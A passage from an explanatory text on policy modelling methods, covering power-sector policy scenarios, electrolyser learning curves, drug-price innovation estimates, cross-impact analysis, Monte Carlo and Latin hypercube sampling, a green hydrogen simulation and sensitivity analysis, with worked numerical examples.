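| Fossil fuel capacity | 4% higher |
| Fossil fuel generation | 19% higher |
| Coal generation | 91% higher |

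The later policies lead to few extra fossil fuel plants. Existing plants run more, and more of them burn coal. Bermel concludes that the policy change slows the move to clean power without reversing it.

The gap between the two scenarios widens over time, which the averages don't show. Emissions under the later policies are 28% higher than under the earlier ones in 2030, and 119% higher in 2035. Measuring from 2021 also raises the share of new capacity that the later policies keep, because everything built between 2021 and 2025 counts as "kept". For example, both scenarios might add 100 gigawatts by 2025, after which the earlier policies add 200 more and the later policies add 100. The later policies then keep 67% of the new capacity measured from 2021, but only 50% measured from 2025. Bermel acknowledges that a 2025 baseline would lower the shares, but prefers 2021 because it covers the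 whole period of the earlier policies.

Both scenarios have the same state policies and the same cap on how much renewable capacity developers can add each year. The cap represents scarce sites and grid connections, and it limits how much more capacity the earlier policies can add. Bermel recommends faster permitting over restoring the wind and solar credits because faster permitting would raise the cap. That may well be right, but comparing the scenarios can't test it, since the cap is the same in both. Bermel also cites better evidence, an earlier estimate from the REPEAT Project, a modelling group, that the country would lose 80% of the emissions cuts expected from the 2022 law by 2030 if the transmission network kept growing at only 1% a year.

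The model also builds essentially no new nuclear or geothermal plants under either set of policies, because its assumptions make them too expensive before 2035. A government therefore could not use it to assess the reactor licence.

Two scenarios cannot separate the effect of the tax credits from that of the pollution rules, because both changed at once. That would take four runs. In the following made-up example, the earlier policies cut emissions by 100 units:

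| | Pollution rules kept | Pollution rules repealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits kept** | 100 | 82 |
| **Credits cut** | 92 | 67 |

Cutting the credits loses 8 units if the rules stay and 15 if they have been repealed. Repealing the rules loses 18 units if the credits stay and 25 if they have been cut. Making both changes loses 33 units, 7 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra loss is an interaction effect, because with fewer wind farms the country needs more fossil power, and without the rules more of that power comes from coal. Bermel therefore makes only the qualitative claim that credits mostly determine how much clean capacity gets built and rules mostly determine how much coal survives. REPEAT (2025) partly separates the two effects by modelling the tax law and the executive branch's repeals as different cases.

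Legal Planet's *Pondering the Effects of Biden's Climate Policies* (2026) argues that the 74% does not mean most of the 2022 law's effect survived, as some readers thought, because part of the downward trend in emissions was already in place. Bermel has no scenario without the law, but a review of many models, *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, found that the law was likely to roughly double emissions cuts by 2035. If half of the earlier scenario's cuts would have happened anyway, keeping 67 units out of 100 means keeping only 17 of the 50 that policy added, or about a third. This is a rough calculation, since the studies differ in scope, but Bermel's results are consistent with it because the later scenario looks much like a projection from before 2021.

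Bermel also expects actual construction through 2028 to fall short of the later scenario, which leaves out permit freezes, stop-work orders and tariffs. A single run per policy does not show the range of outcomes each policy allows. Evolved Energy Research addressed this by generating hundreds of power systems under each set of policies, all close to the lowest possible cost.

### Trade rules and who learns from whom

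The rules so far change the numbers in a model. Rules on trade can also change its form, because they affect whose production counts towards whose experience. Atouife and Jenkins studied this with hydrogen electrolysers. The core of the machine is the stack, which comes in two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). They applied the same experience curve under three structures:

- All stacks learn together.
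- Alkaline and PEM stacks learn separately.
- Each type also learns separately in China and in the West, which makes four curves.

The formula is the same each time, and only the list of stacks that count towards cumulative capacity, X, changes.

Suppose the aim is to cut the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. At Atouife and Jenkins's central learning rate of 20%, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity, X, so X has to grow 8.6-fold. If all stacks learn together, X starts at about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline equipment in the chlorine industry, and has to reach about 207. If PEM learns alone, X starts at about 1 gigawatt and has to reach about 9. Atouife and Jenkins put total spending on stacks at about $60 billion with shared learning and about $3 billion with separate learning. (For shared learning, starting from exactly 24 gigawatts and pricing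 every stack as PEM gives about $70 billion.) The twentyfold difference comes from the starting capacity, since the learning rate is the same in both cases.

The gap matters even more for ambitious targets. Cutting the cost to $100, roughly what a Chinese alkaline stack costs today, takes about $41 billion and 287 gigawatts if PEM learns separately. With shared learning, it takes more than $890 billion and 6,180 gigawatts, about twelve times the capacity of all projects companies had announced worldwide by 2024. With 60 to 140 gigawatts installed worldwide, PEM becomes cheaper than Western alkaline if the types learn separately, but stays more expensive if all stacks learn together.

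Separate learning is plausible for these two types because they use different materials and factories. But assuming it makes PEM look better than it should, since the first few doublings cost little and the learning curve is least reliable for them, as with the company that has built one prototype reactor.

Knowledge crosses borders through joint ventures, licences, engineers who change jobs, and companies that sell factory equipment. Western and Chinese solar companies learned from one another in these ways in the early 2000s. Export controls, limits on foreign investment and tight immigration rules can block these routes. A tariff or a local-content rule, which requires manufacturers to use domestic parts, can push companies into separate supply chains. A model that represents a trade barrier only as a higher import price therefore omits the possibility that production abroad will stop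 lowering costs at home. This effect is uncertain because a foreign company may respond by opening a local factory and bringing its knowledge with it.

Atouife and Jenkins conclude that bringing every region to a given cost takes substantially more production and money in a fragmented world. In their formula, this result depends on how much experience each region starts with. Suppose two regions have 1 gigawatt each and both need to halve their cost. If each learns only from its own gigawatt, each has to add 7.6 gigawatts, or 15.2 in total. Learning together from a base of 2 gigawatts also takes 15.2. But if the regions learned together until a trade barrier went up, each starts with the experience of all 2 gigawatts and has to add 15.2 of its own, for a total of 30.4. An analyst who models a new barrier should therefore include the experience shared before it in each region's starting point.

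The stack accounts for less than half of a project's capital cost. The rest pays for supporting equipment, such as compressors, and for design, permits and construction, which depend heavily on local workers and rules. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for these. In 2030, they cost about $215 per kilowatt more in the United States if each region learns only from its own projects than if all regions learn together. In China the difference is negligible because costs there are already low.

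Together, the assumptions about stacks and the rest of the plant can change the cost of American hydrogen by about $0.75 per kilogram. Hydrogen from natural gas costs only about $1 per kilogram, so these assumptions could determine whether a subsidy programme looks worthwhile. Atouife and Jenkins think small modular reactors probably raise the same problem. A ministry that expects foreign orders to make its reactor cheaper should check how much of the cost comes from factory-made parts and how much from local construction.

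### Drug prices and new medicines

The Inflation Reduction Act also allows Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, to negotiate the prices of some top-selling drugs. Negotiation starts years after a drug goes on sale, but it can affect research long before that, because companies choose which drugs to develop based on the revenue they expect.

Adams describes how CBO models these decisions. A company decides before each of three phases of human trials whether to go on, and it enters the last phase only if

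chance of success × expected revenue > cost of the trial

Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of success, expected revenue of $1 billion if it succeeds, and a final trial that costs $500 million. Multiplying the revenue by the chance of success gives $600 million, which is more than the trial costs, so the company goes ahead. A price rule that cuts revenue by 10% lowers that figure to $540 million, and the company still runs the trial. A 20% cut lowers it to $480 million, and the company drops the drug. The number of drugs lost therefore depends on how many projects are close to breaking even.

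CBO (2023) estimated that the Inflation Reduction Act would prevent 13 of the 1,300 new drugs expected over 30 years. University of Chicago researchers had estimated a loss of 135 drugs by 2039, along with $663 billion of research spending, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Medicare Change Would Cripple Prescription Drug Development* (2022). Commentators often set such figures side by side, as ITIF's *The Inflation Reduction Act Is Negotiating the United States Out of Drug Innovation* (2025) does, but they cover different periods and different legislation. The Chicago figure is for the bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2021. CBO estimated that the same bill would prevent about 5 drugs by 2039, so the gap is even wider when both estimates cover the same bill and period.

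The usual explanation for the gap is the elasticity of research, the percentage by which research falls when revenue falls by 1%. The Chicago team explains its method in a companion paper, *The Impact of HR 5376 on Antiviral Innovation and Patient Health* (Philipson and Durie, 2021), which averages the elasticities from ten studies to get 1.54. Philipson and Durie expected revenue to fall by 15%, which would reduce research on antiviral drugs by 23.1%, and assumed that the number of new drugs would fall in proportion.

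CBO expected the enacted law to reduce worldwide revenue from new drugs by only 1% to 3%. Companies can set launch prices with the law in mind, the price cuts come only after about a decade on the market, and they apply only to Medicare. A 1% loss of drugs from a 2% loss of revenue implies an elasticity of about 0.5. Applying each combination of assumptions to CBO's 1,300 drugs separates the two causes:

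| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue falls 2%** | 13 drugs lost | 40 drugs lost |
| **Revenue falls 15%** | 98 drugs lost | 300 drugs lost |

Changing the elasticity alone triples the loss, while changing the revenue assumption multiplies it by more than seven. So most of the disagreement is about how much revenue drug companies lose under the law. Philipson and Durie attribute the gap to both inputs.

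The elasticity is still uncertain. The ten studies range from 0.22 to 5, with a median of 1.0 and an average pulled up by one high value. The USC Schaeffer Center's *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* argues for a long-run range of 0.25 to 1.5. The Chicago figure is just above that range, and CBO's implied figure is within it. (Gilead, which makes antivirals, funded Philipson and Durie's paper, and the Schaeffer Center's funders include drug companies.) CBO's estimate may also be too low because its model starts with human trials and takes the supply of candidate drugs as given. Healthcare Economist (2025) quotes a critic who expects policy to have its largest direct effect on the discovery research before those trials.

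Newer estimates still disagree. FREOPP, a think tank, calculated that the first ten negotiated prices would lead to 0.62 fewer new drugs in total, while Cogan, Heil and Mulligan (2025), in *Medicare Drug Price Regulation*, argue that the law saves little money and greatly reduces innovation.

In *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, Frank and Graham (2025) compared large drug companies that earned much of their 2019 revenue from Medicare with those that earned less. If the law discouraged research, the first group should have cut back more after the law passed in August 2022. Instead, its research spending rose more, though the difference was statistically significant on only one type of measure. One possible reason is that the law also caps what patients pay for drugs, which increases sales. An analyst who models the law only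 as a price cut would leave out this effect.

Frank and Graham's data end in 2024 and leave out small start-ups, and their method cannot detect a cut that all the companies made equally. Still, the assumed 15% loss of revenue looks too high for the law that Congress passed. In 2026 CBO reported that price negotiation and the limits on price increases had saved less than it first estimated, and that patients were using more drugs than it had expected. Both findings suggest a smaller loss, although the law also makes manufacturers pay a larger share of some patients' costs. The long-run elasticity will take longer to establish, because a drug typically needs about seven years to get from its first human trial to approval.

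## Choosing scenarios and ranges, and running the model many times

The table of drug losses combined two values for the fall in revenue with two for the elasticity of research, giving four results. Scenario builders use the same layout when they pick two uncertain drivers, give each two settings and describe a possible future for each combination. To cover more combinations, analysts give every input a range and run the model thousands of times. In both approaches, choices made before the first run can determine much of the result.

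### Four scenarios from two drivers

*The Futures Toolkit*, a UK government handbook, starts with a list of drivers, the forces that could change the outcome. Participants work through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental drivers, so that a group of engineers, for example, does not list only engineering drivers. They then place each driver on a chart by importance and uncertainty.

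For the reactor, the retirement of old power plants might be important but fairly certain, so it would be the same in every scenario. The price of uranium is uncertain but matters less, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Public funding and the strictness of licensing are important and uncertain, which makes them "critical uncertainties", the drivers that differ between scenarios.

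The handbook recommends starting with at least ten critical uncertainties and describing each as a line between two opposite outcomes. Participants then group related uncertainties until they have two axes. In a project on British society in 2050, one axis was social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other was growth and technological progress, each running from low to high. The four resulting scenarios became the starting point for a set of quantitative models.

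A company developing the reactor might write these four:

| | Licensing takes two years | Licensing takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Large public budget** | The company builds a demonstration plant early and finds several buyers | Public money keeps the company going through the review, but some buyers give up waiting |
| **Small public budget** | The licence arrives before the company can afford a demonstration plant | The company struggles to survive the review |

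The analyst then tests each scenario for consistency by taking its assumptions two at a time and asking whether both could hold for the whole period. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs. In the scenario with a small budget and strict rules, for example, the budget may be too small for a five-year review, because stricter rules require more reviewers. The analyst could lengthen the review or assume that fees from companies cover the cost. The analyst should keep combinations that are merely unlikely.

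The handbook also says the axes should be independent of each other, but funding and licensing may not be. A government that favors nuclear power may both raise the budget and speed up licensing, which would make two of the four scenarios unlikely.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis estimates how far one event changes the probability of others. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a card game that he and Olaf Helmer designed for an aluminium company in the 1960s. Each card had an event and its probability on the front, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. The back listed the resulting changes in the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, as a research budget might.

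Suppose experts put the chance of a larger reactor budget at 50% and the chance of faster licensing at 60%. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have the larger budget and 60 have the faster licensing, so at least 10 must have both, and at most 50 can. If licensing does get faster, the chance of the larger budget must therefore be between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. In general, for events A and B:

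(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

The lower limit is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit is never more than one. An expert who answers 90% has contradicted one of the earlier estimates and has to revise something. Gordon considers such corrections one of the method's main benefits.

If the expert answers 75%, both events happen in 45 of the 100 futures, and the other three combinations follow by subtraction:

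| | Faster licensing | No change in licensing |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger budget** | 45% | 5% |
| **Same budget** | 15% | 35% |

If the two events were independent, each row would be 30% and 20%. Assuming independence would give a larger budget without faster licensing four times the probability that the expert does.

With more events, a computer runs a version of the card game. It picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether the event happens, and adjusts the odds of the remaining events. Once every event is decided, it starts again, and after many rounds it counts how often each event happened. To test a policy, the analyst changes the probabilities that the policy would affect and reruns the game. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, setting the probability of greater government intervention in innovation to 100% raised the chance of declining returns on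 conventional research from 20% to 29%, and the chance that computers would take over much of chemical research from 25% to 30%.

The method requires participants to estimate 90 conditional probabilities for ten events and 1,560 for 40 events, and Gordon warns that they may tire before they finish. He also acknowledges that nobody has shown these conditional estimates to be more accurate than direct ones, and that the method covers only pairs of events.

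The number of scenarios grows even faster than the number of judgements. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, calculate that eleven factors with three possible outcomes each can combine in 177,147 ways. They derive a probability for every combination by solving a series of optimisation problems. This method gives the same answer each time and can tolerate some inconsistency among the experts' estimates. Other cross-impact methods leave out probabilities and have experts rate how strongly the factors affect one another. That is easier and is enough to identify consistent scenarios, but the results cannot be used to calculate expected costs.

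### The dispute over probabilities

Analysts disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities, and climate researchers have debated the question for decades. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) argues that many users need probabilities. An investor values an asset by averaging its possible future earnings, weighted by their probabilities. A policymaker needs to know whether a bad scenario is a remote risk or an imminent danger. Users of ordinary financial scenarios can estimate probabilities from decades of market data, but the climate changes ahead have no precedent.

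People still assign probabilities to scenarios that are published without them. According to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026), studies that use climate scenarios mostly either focus on a few of particular interest or treat all of them equally. Equal treatment is also a judgement about probability, and an arbitrary one, because it depends on how many scenarios were written. For example, the IEA dropped its scenario based on current policies in 2020 and revived it in 2025. Anyone who weighted the agency's scenarios equally would have shifted towards weaker climate policy in 2025 only because that scenario had returned.

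Rebonato and colleagues estimate probabilities in two ways. One starts with the carbon prices that economists recommend and corrects for how far governments have fallen short of such advice. The other leaves out these recommendations and uses the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond a few stated limits. The main limits are today's actual carbon price and the assumption that the world will not spend a larger share of its income on cutting emissions than it spends on health care, 8% to 10%. The two methods give similar results. Median warming by 2100 is about 2.75°C, the chance of more than 3°C is 35% to 40%, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C is at most a few per cent. Both methods use the same limits on spending and the same climate model, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

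In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) argue against a single set of best-estimate probabilities because such numbers can create false certainty. They were answering Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, who wanted experts to supply one because users would otherwise invent their own. Flood defences take a long time to plan and may have to last more than 50 years, while sea-level rise beyond 2050 is very uncertain. A city that plans only for the likely range may face expensive changes later. Lawrence and colleagues would rather look for early actions that make sense in many scenarios, then monitor for signals that plans need to change.

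*The Scenario Culture* (2019) raises the more basic objection that scenario probabilities are ill-defined. A scenario with a "high" electricity price has no definite probability until somebody says how high. The decision maker's own actions can also change how likely a scenario is.

A ministry's budget is a lever it controls, so the ministry should calculate the chance of success at each budget level rather than put a 50% chance on its own budget. The reactor company can reasonably put a probability on the budget because it does not control it.

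For inputs that nobody in the analysis controls, how much an analyst needs to know about the probabilities depends largely on the decision. An investor setting a price needs at least a rough probability. For other decisions, it may be enough to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If the larger reactor budget is better whenever the chance of strict rules is above 30%, a treasury that puts the chance at 50% and a company that puts it at 80% can agree on the budget. An analyst can also use several sets of probabilities, which addresses much of the objection to using a single set.

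A low probability does not by itself justify dropping a scenario. Hausfather and Peters called the highest-emissions scenario in common use highly unlikely, and Lawrence and colleagues agreed that it is not among the most likely. *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* also finds its probability low but not negligible, and recommends keeping it in stress tests.

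Another way to estimate a scenario's likelihood is to compare it with a large set of model runs. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* does this for carbon dioxide, using integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and emissions or climate. The estimate depends on the input ranges the modellers chose.

### Choosing the ranges

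A scenario gives each input a single value or path. To run the model many times, the analyst instead gives each input a range and a distribution, which sets how often the runs use values from each part of the range. A uniform distribution makes every value equally likely, while a normal distribution favours values near the middle. A truncated normal distribution also excludes values beyond a limit, which can rule out impossible inputs such as a negative construction time.

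A careless range can decide the result before the model runs. Suppose a technology's cost has to fall from 100 to 60 after three doublings of production. That takes a learning rate of at least 15.7%. Three analysts each choose a range ten percentage points wide and draw from it uniformly:

| Range for the learning rate | Runs that reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0% |
| 10% to 20% | 43% |
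| 15% to 25% | 93% |

Published learning rates for electrolysers differ by more than this. Atouife and Jenkins used 20% for the stack and 10% for the rest of the plant. Van Eijden's master's thesis, *Forecasting Costs Electrolysers* (2025), fitted the experience curve to past prices and found only 3.3% for PEM electrolysers. At that rate, three doublings reduce a cost of 100 to 90. For alkaline electrolysers, the best fit showed cost rising with production, though the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An analyst who assumes that learning rates must be positive excludes this result.

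Ranges also affect which inputs appear important. Burton and colleagues varied coal and gas prices by two standard deviations around a regional average, but varied growth in electricity demand by 20% up or down. These ranges may not be equally wide, since nobody knows what share of possible futures the 20% covers. In their runs, building a solar plant took between six and eighteen months and connecting it to the grid took up to another year, so the total could vary fivefold, from six months to two and a half years. Lead times had a large effect on their global results, which a narrower range would have reduced. They took the range from published data, but the ranking of inputs still holds only for the ranges used.

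### Inputs that move together

Drawing each input independently can make the spread of results too narrow or too wide. Suppose the time to develop the reactor and the time to license it each have a standard deviation of two years. The standard deviation of the total is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the two times are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 2.8 years. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 3.5 years, and with −0.5 it is 2 years.

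The correlation between development time and licensing time could be positive or negative. A government that loses interest in reactors may cut the research budget and leave the regulator short of staff, so both stages take longer. After an accident abroad, a government might spend more on research, which shortens development, but also tighten the rules, which lengthens licensing.

The simplest remedy is to put related inputs under one control. In each region, Burton and colleagues used a single setting between 0 and 1 to move upfront subsidies together with feed-in tariffs, which are guaranteed payments for electricity. With five regions and three groups of policies, they had 15 policy inputs instead of a separate one for every instrument, technology and year. However, the runs cannot separate the effect of the subsidies from that of the tariffs.

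Another remedy is to draw the inputs in order. In the cross-impact example, the computer would first draw faster licensing with a 60% chance. It would then draw the larger budget with a 75% chance if licensing had become faster and a 12.5% chance otherwise. Over many runs, this reproduces the four percentages in the table.

An analyst who wants to compare levers should vary them separately, even if governments usually change them together. If a ministry asks what the larger budget would do on its own, the analyst needs runs that change the budget while keeping the licensing time fixed.

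### Three ways to sample

Monte Carlo sampling draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats. The share of runs that reach the success threshold estimates the probability of success. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the probability and N is the number of runs. With 10,000 runs and a probability of 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point. More runs reduce this error, but they don't correct for a badly chosen input range.

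With few runs, random draws leave gaps in an input's range. If an analyst divides the range into four equally likely quarters and draws four random values, the chance that every quarter gets one is only 9%. Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. For N runs, the analyst divides each input's range into N equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles the values before combining them with those of the other inputs. Shuffling makes the inputs nearly independent, so inputs that move together need to be paired in a way that preserves their correlation.

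Burton and colleagues covered 30 inputs with 500 runs chosen this way. Trying only two values of each input in every combination would have taken more than a billion. They used 80% of the runs to fit emulators, fast statistical approximations of the full model, and tested them on the other 20%. They then drew 20,000 samples for each policy scenario from the emulators, including the emulators' own uncertainty, which grows with distance from the runs that trained them. (How many runs an analyst needs also depends on the sensitivity measure.)

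Neither method handles rare events well. Roponen and Salo point out that an unlikely scenario appears in only a small fraction of simulated futures, although its consequences may be severe. Importance sampling draws such cases more often than they would occur and then gives them less weight.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a reactor accident abroad that would delay licensing everywhere. About 10 of 1,000 ordinary runs would include the accident, too few to estimate what happens after it. The analyst can instead include it in half the runs. Each of those 500 runs gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the reactor being studied misses its threshold in 80% of the runs with the accident and 20% of those without, the overall chance of missing it is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.6%.

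The standard error on the 80% would be about 13 percentage points with 10 accident runs, but it is under 2 with 500. The estimate for futures without the accident becomes slightly less precise, because it now uses 500 runs instead of 990. If somebody later argues that the chance of an accident is 3%, the analyst can change the weights without rerunning the model.

### A simulation of green hydrogen

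*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) uses Monte Carlo sampling to study how fast green hydrogen could grow. Green hydrogen is made by electrolysers that run on renewable electricity. The world had about 0.6 gigawatts of electrolysers in 2021, and scenarios that meet the Paris climate agreement need 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050.

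The model is an S-curve whose ceiling rises over time:

C(t + 1) = C(t) + b × C(t) × (1 − C(t)/M(t))

C is the installed capacity, b is the growth rate while capacity is far below the ceiling, and M is the ceiling, which represents demand. The ceiling rises because a market for hydrogen has to be built, with new pipelines and new customers, whereas wind and solar farms could sell into an existing electricity market.

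For the EU, Odenweller and colleagues set the three inputs as follows:

- **Initial capacity in 2023** has an average of 0.92 gigawatts and a minimum of 0.26, the capacity already operating or under construction for that year. The average assumes that companies complete 30% of the projects still at the feasibility stage.
- **The growth rate** has an average of 50% a year and a minimum of 15%. It comes from the growth of European wind and solar power in seven-year periods between 1995 and 2010, when both grew fastest.
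- **Demand** follows policy targets of 6 gigawatts in 2024, 100 in 2030 and 500 in 2050, with straight lines in between. Investors act on these targets five years ahead.

The team ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing initial capacity and growth independently of each other from truncated normal distributions. Demand followed the same path in every run, but the team tested other assumptions about how far ahead investors look.

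A single path shows why the early results are so low. In 2023 investors respond to the demand expected in 2028, about 69 gigawatts. If capacity starts at 0.92 gigawatts and the growth rate is 50% a year, the next year's capacity is 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.92 × (1 − 0.92/69) = 1.37 gigawatts. Repeating the step gives about 15 gigawatts in 2030, well short of the target of 100. The study used quarterly steps, which change the figure slightly. The ceiling set by expected demand has little effect this early, and the path falls short because seven years of 50% growth multiply the starting capacity only about seventeenfold.

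Odenweller and colleagues then repeated the simulation with faster growth rates, which averaged 126% a year. They took these rates from precedents including American aircraft production in the Second World War, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China and smartphones.

| Result | Growth like wind and solar | Emergency-style growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the EU reaches 100 gigawatts by 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
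| EU share of final energy in 2030 | Under 1%, with a probability of at least 75% | 0.8% to 4.5% (middle half of runs) |
| EU share in 2040, middle half of runs | 3.2% to 11.2% | 11.7% to 12.9% |
| Global share in 2040, middle half of runs | 0.7% to 3.3% | 6.6% to 7.8% |
| Median year of fastest growth in the EU | About 2040 | Before 2035 |

If green hydrogen grows much as wind and solar did, it will probably stay below 1% of final energy (the energy delivered to users) through 2030 in the EU and through 2035 worldwide.

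The wide range for 2040 comes mostly from timing. An S-curve passes quickly through its steep middle, so in any one year most paths are either still low or already near the ceiling. Around 2038 the EU results form two clusters, even though each input's distribution has a single peak. The average for that year would describe an outcome that few runs produce. The clusters depend partly on the form of the model. With the Gompertz curve, the results are spread widely and evenly, with no visible clusters before 2050, but hydrogen is still scarce in the early years.

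Changing one input's distribution raised the chance of meeting the EU's 2030 target from 0.2% to 49%, so the choice of precedents matters far more than the precision of 10,000 runs. Both sets of precedents are success stories, and even the slower case may be generous, because wind and solar were the fastest-growing energy technologies on record. Carbon Brief's *Can ‘green hydrogen’ grow fast enough for 1.5C?* (2023), an article by the study's own team, calculates that meeting the target would require EU capacity to double every year after 2024, even if companies completed 30% of the projects at the feasibility stage by then. In the faster set, only American wartime production grew faster than that. The team left out Covid vaccinations, which spread faster still, because it considered them too different from electrolysers.

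The range for 2040 under emergency growth is narrow, 11.7% to 12.9%, because most of those runs have reached the ceiling set by demand, which the study did not vary. With investors looking five years ahead, the targets allow 400 gigawatts in 2040, and 12.9% of final energy corresponds to roughly 380. We can therefore infer little from the range about how certain that demand is.

Odenweller and colleagues state that all their probabilities assume continuous policy support, so no run includes a repeal. The independent draws also leave out a likely connection, since a government that helps more projects start by 2023 may also support faster growth afterwards. Accounting for that connection would probably widen the range of results. Including repeals would add more runs at the low end.

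In the thesis that estimated electrolyser learning rates, van Eijden reused the set-up with a 2025 start and ran it separately for the two main types, alkaline and PEM. In the median run, alkaline capacity would have to grow 46% a year and PEM capacity 49% to reach the IEA's net-zero path by 2050, compared with past growth of around 39%.

The hydrogen study assigns probabilities to the paths within each case but not to the cases themselves. A planner who gave emergency-style growth a one-in-ten chance would estimate about a 5% chance of meeting the EU's 2030 target. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the planner's one-in-ten guess, which the 10,000 runs do not test.

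## Ranking the assumptions by their effect

The hydrogen study had only three inputs, and the growth rate clearly mattered a lot. With thirty uncertain inputs, the important ones are much harder to spot, so analysts score each input and rank the inputs by score. Different scoring methods can rank the same inputs differently, as an example with only eight runs can show.

### Eight possible costs

Suppose a reactor costs 100 today, and a ministry wants to know what it will cost in ten years. Three inputs are uncertain. The learning rate is 10% or 20%. Funding pays for 0.3 or 0.6 doublings of cumulative production a year. A licensing rule either delays the start of production by four years or causes no delay. The cost in ten years is

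100 × (1 − learning rate)^(doublings per year × years of production)

With the higher learning rate, the larger budget and the delay, there are 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 doublings, and the cost is 100 × 0.8^3.6 = 44.8. The other cases work the same way:

| Learning rate | Doublings per year | Cost with no delay | Cost with a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 53.1 | 68.4 |
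| 20% | 0.3 | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 26.2 | 44.8 |

All eight cases are equally likely, and the success threshold is a cost of 50. Two of the eight reach it.

### Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis starting from the worst-case cost of 82.7, the higher learning rate lowers the cost to 66.9, the larger budget to 68.4, and removing the delay to 72.9. Learning has the largest effect, followed closely by funding. No single change brings the cost down to the threshold of 50, so a ministry that saw only these results might give up on reaching it. But the higher learning rate and the larger budget together lower the cost to 44.8, even with the delay.

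Analysts often draw such results as a tornado chart, which has a horizontal bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. The base case is usually in the middle of the ranges. Here that means a learning rate of 15%, 0.45 doublings a year and a two-year delay, which give a cost of 55.7. The bars would run between these values:

| Input | Cost at its worse value | Cost at its better value |
|---|---|---|
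| Learning rate | 68.4 | 44.8 |
| Funding | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| Delay | 64.5 | 48.1 |

The ranking is the same from this base as from the worst case, but the practical advice is the opposite. Any one of the three improvements is enough to reach 50 from this base, but no single one is enough from the worst case.

The ranking can also change with the base case. When the base case has the lower learning rate, the larger budget and the delay, the delay matters more than funding, because removing the delay saves 15.3 while going back to the smaller budget adds 14.3.

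*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) describes the limits of these charts. A tornado chart has only two points for each input, so it cannot show a curved relationship. A spider chart plots the output against percentage changes in each input and can show curves, but it uses the same percentages for every input, which is rarely realistic. For example, a licensing review could easily take twice as long as planned, but a learning rate is unlikely to turn out twice as high.

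### How much a one-at-a-time analysis misses

The best-known objection to one-at-a-time analysis is geometric. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, with the base case at its centre. Changing one input at a time traces a cross within the circle that just touches the square's sides. The circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the corresponding ball fills 52% of the cube, and with ten it fills about 0.25%. With 30 inputs, as in Burton and colleagues' model of the power sector, it fills about two parts in a hundred trillion.

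Saltelli and Annoni made this argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that the 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the tests cover only the cross and not the rest of the ball.

A one-at-a-time analysis can rank the inputs correctly even though it leaves most of the input space untested. A thousand random runs also leave nearly all of a ten-dimensional cube empty. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, a few runs that vary one input at a time are enough to predict the cost in every corner of the cube. The untested corners become a problem when inputs interact, and a one-at-a-time analysis cannot show whether they do.

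Changing one input at a time is common even where it is unsuitable. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 41% used a global method, 34% changed one input at a time, and the rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Fifty-seven papers (20%) changed one input at a time in a model that was clearly nonlinear.

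That share rises from 20% to 37% if the 125 papers whose method or model was unclear are left out, and to 65% if they all count as flawed. The 20% is the most solid of the three figures. The paper's title claims more than the review shows. The team judged the methods without redoing the analyses, so even the 20% covers rankings that are unreliable, some of which may be correct.

Sensitivity analysis is weaker in research on investment. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 articles on real options, a method for valuing the freedom to postpone, expand or abandon a project. Of these articles, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two at a time, and only four articles used a global method. About two-thirds tested just two to five inputs.

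Modellers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. Any change in the output must then come from that input. Large simultaneous changes are also more likely to crash the model, although Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage of global methods because the crashes expose errors in the code. A less defensible reason is that an honest global analysis may produce a wider range of results than the client wants.

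### Morris screening

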